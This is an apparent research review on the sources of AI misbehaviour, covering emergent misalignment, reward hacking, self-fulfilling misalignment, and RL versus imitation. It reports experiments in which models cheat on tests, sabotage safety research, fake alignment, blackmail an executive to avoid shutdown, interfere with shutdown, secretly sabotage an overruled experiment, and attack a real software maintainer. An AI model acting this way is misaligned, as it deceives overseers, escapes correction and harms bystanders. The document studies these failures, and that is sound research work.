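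This suggests that the training amplified a character the network had already learned. Wang and colleagues found further support by training OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far too little information to describe a villain, but the model became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to a million web documents. The best-matching documents were about villains, domination and the harm they did.

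In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the network's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training examples. After the training, closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, such as turning bad medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

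They also did not find a single internal direction for evil. Removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

These results count against the theory that a single bad character takes over every conversation. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which training strengthens several bad characters and the prompt influences which one appears. Li and colleagues measured distance inside the network before the harmful training, so what spreads still depends on concepts the network already had, most of which it had learned from human text.

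Wang and colleagues easily undid the damage in their experiment. After 35 short training steps on secure code, almost none of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. After they retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it passed the standard test but still gave occasional misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code.

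### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Developers accidentally reward cheating when a coding agent cheats its way past a weak test during training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported using RL to train models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating, with hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to be aligned.

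Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent. Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable worked better. The models still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

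In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. It learned to cheat on nearly all of 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and became more misaligned as it did so. Models whose prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. However, another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from permitting the cheating, and Wang and colleagues had found that learning to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment.

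Reward hacking needs no human data, as the boat that circled for points showed. But nothing in the boat's training connected collecting power-ups with telling lies, whereas human writing connects cheating with lying and sabotage because the same sort of person often does all three. In a model trained on that writing, a goal-dependent failure such as reward hacking can therefore spread to the much wider range of bad behavior that people associate with it. The permission experiments are good evidence for this because they changed only what the cheating meant and kept the tasks and available tricks the same.

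A less reassuring explanation for part of the benefit is that the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees something like the permission. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that a prompt had told it to give. When they later asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none under similar harmless prompts. Both explanations could be right, since a permission can change what an act implies and also serve as a cue.

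### Do agents cheat because others do?

The influence of human text might also explain why cheating spreads between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to report the task if it was impossible. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

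People also break rules more readily when others have got away with it, and Vaid suggests that language models have learned a similar sensitivity to group norms. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The record may have been useful to those agents mainly because it showed a method that worked.

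Some agents cheated with no teammate to imitate, so imitating a teammate can't be the whole explanation. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. The agents may have read the sentence as permission, or as information about what the grader would reward. The second reading fits o3's growing preference for its grader over the user.

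Following others doesn't require human data. An agent that had not been trained on text followed a bot between coloured spheres. Vaid's agents, by contrast, changed their behaviour in response to a written label such as "accepted", which depends on understanding language. But every model in the study had learned from human text, so the experiments can't show whether the main cause was human-like conformity, a habit of pleasing graders or plain reuse of a working method.

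Human text doesn't make the result inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. For Luna, the influence came mostly from the current conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

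### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

All these models had further training after they learned to predict text. A system that only imitated people might avoid the worst dangers, because we are familiar with people and no person has ever taken over the world. Whether this is right depends partly on what predicting text requires.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write is harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 101 and 103, then writes down the product, 10,403, followed by the two primes. A model predicting this text is given 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, this would be far beyond any human mind. The prediction task therefore doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people it predicts, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if such a system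 thought as people do.

The first half of this argument is sound, and it also means that an imitator's answers can exceed human ability while looking like human text. A perfect predictor shown a huge product in that format would write down its factors, and the line would look as if a person had written it. But the argument concerns the most that the task could demand, and a real model falls well short of perfect prediction. Being able to find factors also doesn't give a system aims. The features that respond to the same traits in human characters and in the Assistant suggest that current networks use some human concepts, even if they handle others as strangely as the network that added by rotating angles.

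Cohen and Hutter argue instead, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, so training for accurate imitation discourages that outcome. They then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway.

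In three of these arguments, the imitator contains a planner. Yudkowsky argues in one that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices could seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part of the system's experience, its choices would only have affected the computation it runs in. It needs to understand the outside world to predict people, but the simplest assumption that fits its experience is that its choices have no effect there. Yudkowsky has also argued that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might discover that taking control is the best plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out.

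The third is deceptive alignment, in which a hidden planner imitates people well until training ends. Cohen and Hutter argue that, while it waits, such a planner only approves the output of the part of the network that really imitates, so training would tend to erode the planner or put its part of the network to better use. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive. They also note that the examples in Hubinger and colleagues' paper involve agents trained by reward, and caution against assuming the same result for imitators.

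There are two more arguments that an imitator could settle on the wrong explanation of its data. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". The reply is that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from optimal ones, since its data is full of human plans that are far from optimal. Paul Christiano raised the stranger possibility that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that any such hypothesis has a simpler alternative that produces the same data without the broadcasters.

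Their case about extinction is strong. It gives much less reason to expect a model to avoid ordinary wrongdoing, because a model that lies, cheats or sabotages its employer is still a good imitation of some people. The historical premise is also about individuals, who work at human speed and can't copy themselves. A company could run a million copies of an imitator, each indistinguishable from a person, and together they could do things no person has done. The argument also covers only accurate imitation, while today's assistants learn from rewards for results as well, and those rewards don't favour human methods.

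The last of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter draw from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that a model might conclude from its recent output that it is in a story about an AI that becomes superintelligent, and continue the story to its usual end. The paperclip completion shows how readily a model can take on such a role, although the user in that case still received a harmless answer. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works. This reply is weaker for an agent with access to real tools. Like a human criminal, it can try one step, see what happens and choose the next, so an agent playing a fictional villain could do real damage without knowing how to take over the world.

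## Do models misbehave because they have read about misbehaving AI?

The training text of language models includes a great deal about AI going wrong, such as science fiction about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots that behaved badly, and research papers explaining why an advanced AI might deceive its makers. When developers then tell a model that it is an AI, it might infer that AIs lie and resist shutdown, and do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it is common, some failures that look like a machine pursuing a dangerous goal are data-dependent, and developers could prevent them by changing the training text.

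### An experiment that changed the reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on different text about AI. The first read ordinary web text. The second read web text from which a filter had removed most documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. The third model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

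Other language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained why the AI chose one action over another.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offers the AI some benefit, such as survival or more resources. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

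| What the model read about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The held-out questions, which came from a textbook, are a fairer test than the main questions because the researchers wrote no synthetic documents about them. For each main question, they wrote thousands of documents describing the same situation. The benefit of good examples carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from bad examples did not.

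The timing of the synthetic documents also mattered. In further runs, the researchers added them only in a short stage at the end of pretraining. Documents about bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices to 73.5% on the main questions and 67.9% on the held-out ones, while documents about good AIs cut both rates to below 1%.

The last column of the table shows the results after all four models had learned from the same example conversations and preferred answers, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read extra documents about bad AIs now behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it has already seen described. But when the bad examples came at the end of pretraining, the model still chose the bad option 43% of the time after the same further training.

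### What does the remaining 31% mean?

Some or all of the filtered model's bad choices may have been guesses, so its 31% score doesn't tell us what share of bad choices have nothing to do with stories about AI. A model that guesses will choose the bad option half the time, so it would score 31% if it guessed on 62% of the questions and chose the good option on the rest. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were close to chance, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI is supposed to behave.

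The filtered model's training text still included many descriptions of people who lie, seek power and fear death, and the model could have applied these to an AI. The 31% therefore doesn't measure what would remain without human data, since people had written nearly all of that text.

Guessing also makes the 45% hard to interpret. The researchers presented every question with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position more than the other models did, so some of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from the order of the options rather than from beliefs about AI.

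The 9% score is much stronger evidence, because neither guessing nor a preference for the first option could produce a score that low. The model must have recognised and favoured the good option. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reading about good AIs helps than that ordinary writing about AI does harm.

Even the 9% figure measures only which of two written actions a model prefers. The models were too small to carry out long tasks as agents, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would act on that preference. The documents also closely resembled the test. In another run, fiction with less direct lessons, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less.

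### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment with a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs and another on the same number about bad AIs. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included RL with verifiable rewards on maths, coding and other questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

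On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good documents did best and the model trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and all three models chose the good option much more often than Tice's models did.

The pattern did not hold in conversations. On most tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the model that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs did better. On every conversation test, both did at least as well as the model that had read neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the models, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

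The researchers also tested the models as agents, for example by checking whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding tasks. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

The experiment is also close to a controlled comparison of different amounts of RL, because the researchers tested each model repeatedly during training. On every conversation test except one about blackmail, behaviour improved as RL continued, even though the rewards had nothing to do with ethics. In tests unlike the documents, the amount of RL mattered more than which documents the model had read. These results are evidence against the simple view that more training on tasks makes a model behave worse, but they are weaker evidence about the long, difficult agentic tasks that developers now use in training.

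OpenAI's experiment shows that a modest number of extra good or bad examples makes little difference to realistic behaviour once a model has gone through this kind of RL. It doesn't show that ordinary writing about AI is harmless, because the researchers added documents but removed none, so all three models had already read the usual stories and warnings.

### Why did Claude resort to blackmail?

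Blackmail was also the conversation test where reading about good AIs, rather than bad ones, clearly helped. The scenario comes from experiments that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes an AI that monitors a fictional company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from several other companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

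Anthropic researchers later considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks. The third possibility was that safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text to expect from an AI.

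Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act. They think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the model were only working out how to achieve its assigned goal, the name should make no difference. The result fits the persona selection model, since safety training seems to have attached good behaviour to the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

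The researchers also trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, training on 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate about as much.

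The model seems to learn what kind of character it is playing, and to learn more from the character's reasons than from its actions. This fits the results better than the idea that it merely memorised how such plots end, because then training on thousands of similar plots with better endings should have worked best.

None of this proves that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. Good examples could reduce bad behaviour whatever had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that training on other tasks was not the cause, partly because alignment kept improving during RL. But that RL run used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it couldn't show what training on coding or other work would do. OpenAI's experiment did use maths and coding, and blackmail was the only conversation test where more RL did not help.

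### Does later training matter more?

The strongest doubts about self-fulfilling misalignment come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. Some readers worried that future models would learn from the scenario, and Tice and colleagues used a passage from it to generate their question about the AI designing its successor.

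AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining text has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like a robot from a film. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most internet text comes from people who care less about these things. If a comparatively small amount of later training can instill these values, the group argues, there is little reason to worry about one more story about misbehaving AI among billions of documents.

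The paper itself warns about training on difficult tasks, which it expects to teach models to care about success and treat other considerations as obstacles. Its example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that edited a file its users had told it to leave alone, then looked for workarounds when Replit blocked its access.

In an experiment by Hu (2025), Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often reward hacks. The model then reward hacked more often, but further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

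These are good reasons to expect later training to outweigh pretraining in the situations it covers. Outside those situations, models can still misbehave. Claude 4 behaved well in most conversations but threatened people in the blackmail tests, where it had tools and a reason to use them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So pretraining could have little influence on average but still matter in unfamiliar situations, which are also the hardest to test.

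The AI Futures Project also argues that if stories about bad AIs can make models worse, stories about good ones should make them better, and developers can produce as many of those as they like. This argument doesn't depend on who is right about the size of the effect. Tice's and Kutasov's results support it, although OpenAI's suggest that the type of document matters.

### What each explanation predicts

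If an AI agent disables its own off switch during a test, it might be copying a story from its training data, it might have misunderstood what its users wanted, or it might have worked out that staying on would help it achieve a goal.

If a model misbehaves because it is copying a story, its behaviour should depend on what it has read, how closely the situation resembles a familiar plot and which character it is playing. It might misbehave even when this achieves nothing. If it is confused by its instructions, clearer ones should solve the problem, whatever it has read. If it is reasoning towards a goal, it should misbehave when this would help and stop when it wouldn't. Blocking one route to the goal should make it look for another, and changing its name should have little effect.

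Shutdown tests provide some evidence that confusion can explain misbehavior. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research reported that several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working through simple tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

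A model that valued its own survival, or was acting out a story about a machine that fights to live, would not accept shutdown because of one clarifying sentence, so the reply counts against both readings of the original test. It doesn't rule out reasoning towards a goal, because a model trying to finish its assigned tasks would also disable an off switch until it learned that shutdown took priority. In Palisade's later paper, several models also interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to.

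The blackmail is harder to explain as confusion, because models often recognised what they were doing. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model with the goal of serving American interests calls its plan an "ethical gray area" that "could be considered blackmail". It argues that it can't serve those interests if it is shut down, which is the standard argument for instrumental convergence applied to its own goal.

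But an AI that must survive to complete its mission is also a stock character in fiction, so the model's written reasoning looks the same whether it is planning or repeating a familiar story. Changing the name and the reading material gives better evidence, and both results suggest that a learned character plays some part.

A model could also take an aim from a character and then plan carefully to achieve it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional research project that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The AI agent running the experiment had objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly intervened in another eight. In one run it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would probably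 restart it, so it needed to be subtle.

The instructions were clear, and nobody had asked the model to defend this ability. The model's aim resembles that of a conscientious insider in a story, but to choose secrecy it had to work out how the team would react. The other 220 runs, which used 11 other models, produced only one case of secret sabotage. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the models, because they had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and had tailored this one partly to Gemini.

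### An attack on a real target

All these tests used fictional people, so a model could reasonably suspect that nobody would get hurt. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

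Confusion seemed a plausible explanation at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet and didn't yet know when the models had understood that their actions were real. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

Testers had caused that misunderstanding in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet. In the UK case, Mythos 5 came up with the false claim about the maintainer without any such statement from the testers.

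The institute then replayed the incident in a safe simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The attack rate didn't fall, and Mythos 5 continued in every run even with all 16 in place. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

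An explicit note not to attack had a much larger effect, cutting attacks to three in 25 runs. In the shutdown tests, too, a direct instruction produced most of the improvement. But a simple misunderstanding can't explain why the model continued when its own answers showed that it had the relevant facts, or why it sometimes ignored the note.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the person was fake, although many real programmers use them. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. If the model had just been confused, some of its errors should have favoured stopping.

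Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they had no detailed information about the training.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 chose not to attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm they might do. A model reasoning towards a goal would behave like this, and would attack more often as it got better at overcoming the obstacles.

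Three newer Claude models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it said that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that there was nobody to harm.

Stories about evil AI explain these attacks less well than they explain the blackmail, because nobody had threatened to replace the model and it was trying to finish a technical exercise. Its disregard for a bystander resembles other cases of reward hacking, which also occurs in systems trained without human data. Its excuses are more likely to have come from human text, which is full of people convincing themselves that what they want to do is acceptable.

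A more direct test would remove text about AI from the pretraining data of one of two capable models, give both the same RL, and then put both through the institute's replay. Tice and colleagues removed such text, but their models were too small to work as agents. OpenAI tested a more capable model but didn't remove any text. If both models attacked equally often, text about AI could not be the main cause. Other human text might still be, because a model can learn to make excuses from people who never mention AI.

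## What changes when reinforcement learning replaces imitation?

A model trained on human text picks up human habits, such as making excuses, while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches it whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not people behave that way. Developers use more RL than they used to, and some researchers want AI to learn mostly through RL. As RL replaces imitation, failures that come from copying people should become rarer, but copying people may also be why today's models are fairly mild.

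### An era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI companies have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system in mathematics, coding or science. Existing text also doesn't contain theorems that no one has discovered yet. They want AI agents to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and seeing what happens.

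AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more using a proof checker, so people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from.

Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn continuously for months or years and reason in whatever way works best, possibly not in human language. The agents' rewards would come from measured results. An expert who rates a cake recipe is predicting how the cake will taste, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted. Both are human judgments, but learning from the eater's report lets an agent discover a good recipe that experts would have rejected.

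"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also proposes controlling such agents with a neural network that sets their reward by combining measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination based on their feedback, so a little human data could steer a great deal of learning. If an agent making paperclips began to alarm people, their alarm would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

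Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that abandoning human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Real experiments, such as drug trials, also take time, which might slow an AI trying to improve itself.

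Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts much of the forecast but thinks the safety plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that a step counter attached to a paint shaker will record many steps that nobody took. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could increase its reward by stealing money to pay for tutors or by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent has a reason to pressure the user into reporting it. Using feedback to choose among a hundred kinds of reward doesn't help if the agent can exploit them all.

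Developers usually deal with such problems by switching the agent off and correcting the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent is capable enough to foresee the correction and plan around it. His paint shaker example is ordinary reward hacking, which researchers have seen many times, but his bribed examiner example assumes an agent that plans years ahead.

### Two sources of competence

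Byrnes makes a broader argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). Random actions would almost never prove a theorem or build a successful company, so an AI that does something impressive must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI does what a skilled person would do in the same situation, or it searches for actions that achieve its goals.

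Byrnes argues that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. Pretraining makes a model write as people do, whether or not it has a goal of imitating them. When people are kind in writing, they are rarely hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that copies their kindness will usually stay kind when circumstances change. Byrnes therefore takes Claude's apparent niceness largely at face value, especially in versions trained before developers used much RL with verifiable rewards.

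An agent that learns only from rewards can't pick up kindness by imitating people. It can learn what people want and feel, but that knowledge gives it no reason to care. Byrnes expects "it's bad to lie" to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying", because the agent loses no reward for a lie that nobody notices. He thinks such an agent would be ruthless unless its designers found a reward function that made it care about people. Human brains seem to have something like this reward function, but nobody knows how to write it down.

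The last step of the argument is that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Either language models will stay close to human knowledge until another kind of AI overtakes them, or developers will change them so that they rely on searching for outcomes. In both cases, the systems that go far beyond us will lack what keeps today's models mild. Byrnes expects another kind of AI to overtake language models. In early 2026, he told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that if he had to pick a number, he would put the chance of disaster at 90%.

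### How much comes from imitation?

Byrnes illustrates the role of imitation with the example of asking a model for a difficult proof. The chances of success in the table are his guesses. The last column converts each improvement into bits, where one bit is a doubling of that chance.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
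| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some behaviours the model has already learned over others, and rarely builds behaviour from scratch.

The 95% depends heavily on the untrained model's chance of writing the answer, which mostly reflects the answer's length. An untrained model that picked evenly from 100,000 tokens would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token text. For a 100-token text, the chance would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would rise to 99.5% even if RL did exactly as much as before. For a short answer with a starting chance of 10⁻¹⁰, the share would fall to 74%. Many of pretraining's bits account for things that any answer needs, such as real words in a sensible order.

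Later training contributes about eight bits in all three cases. Eight bits is enough to raise the rate of correct proofs from one in a thousand attempts to 300 in a thousand, or the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to 30%. So even if imitation supplies nearly all of a model's ability, the small contribution from later training can decide how the model behaves. Byrnes warns that his rule of thumb may fail if developers scale up RL.

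### Does RL add abilities or select them?

Researchers have tested Byrnes's claim about pretraining by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its success rate to 30% with RL makes the model far more useful, but it could already find the solution. If RL adds a new ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

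In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the original models caught up with the RL-trained ones. They concluded that RL with verifiable rewards mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the changes that make a model better at reasoning after RL. RL had raised a small model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the answers, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered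 35% of the gain.

The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the original model's success rate fell to 4.5%. RL seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, which is more useful than just writing "Wait" more often. With 256 attempts per problem, the original and trained models each solved about 61% of problems.

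These results support Byrnes, but they come from mathematics, which pretraining covers well. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled everything their models learned. They pretrained small models on computer-generated arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, then applied RL. On problems of that length, RL made the models more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but not more likely to solve it at least once in 128 attempts. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, the success rate over 128 attempts rose too, including on problems with 15 to 20 steps.

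RL still depended on what the models had learned in pretraining. When pretraining included almost no problems set in a particular context, such as a school when most were set in zoos, the models couldn't solve those problems even after RL. But if 1% of the pretraining data consisted of simple examples from the new context, RL could extend the skill to much harder ones. A program generated all of this data, so the pretraining that RL builds on doesn't have to use human data.

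More informative rewards can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a particular string that it initially wrote only about 0.5% of the time. A reward for exact matches taught it nothing, but a reward for getting closer raised its success rate to nearly 50%. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL to a model early in pretraining improved its performance on school mathematics, whether it had one attempt or 32.

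RL seems to add most on long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote code, queried databases, used tools and crossed a grid of ice and holes. The RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the original agents as the number of attempts grew. Yet when both faced the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next step less than half the time. It was stronger at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted an error, it chose better about two-thirds of the time and went on to complete 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

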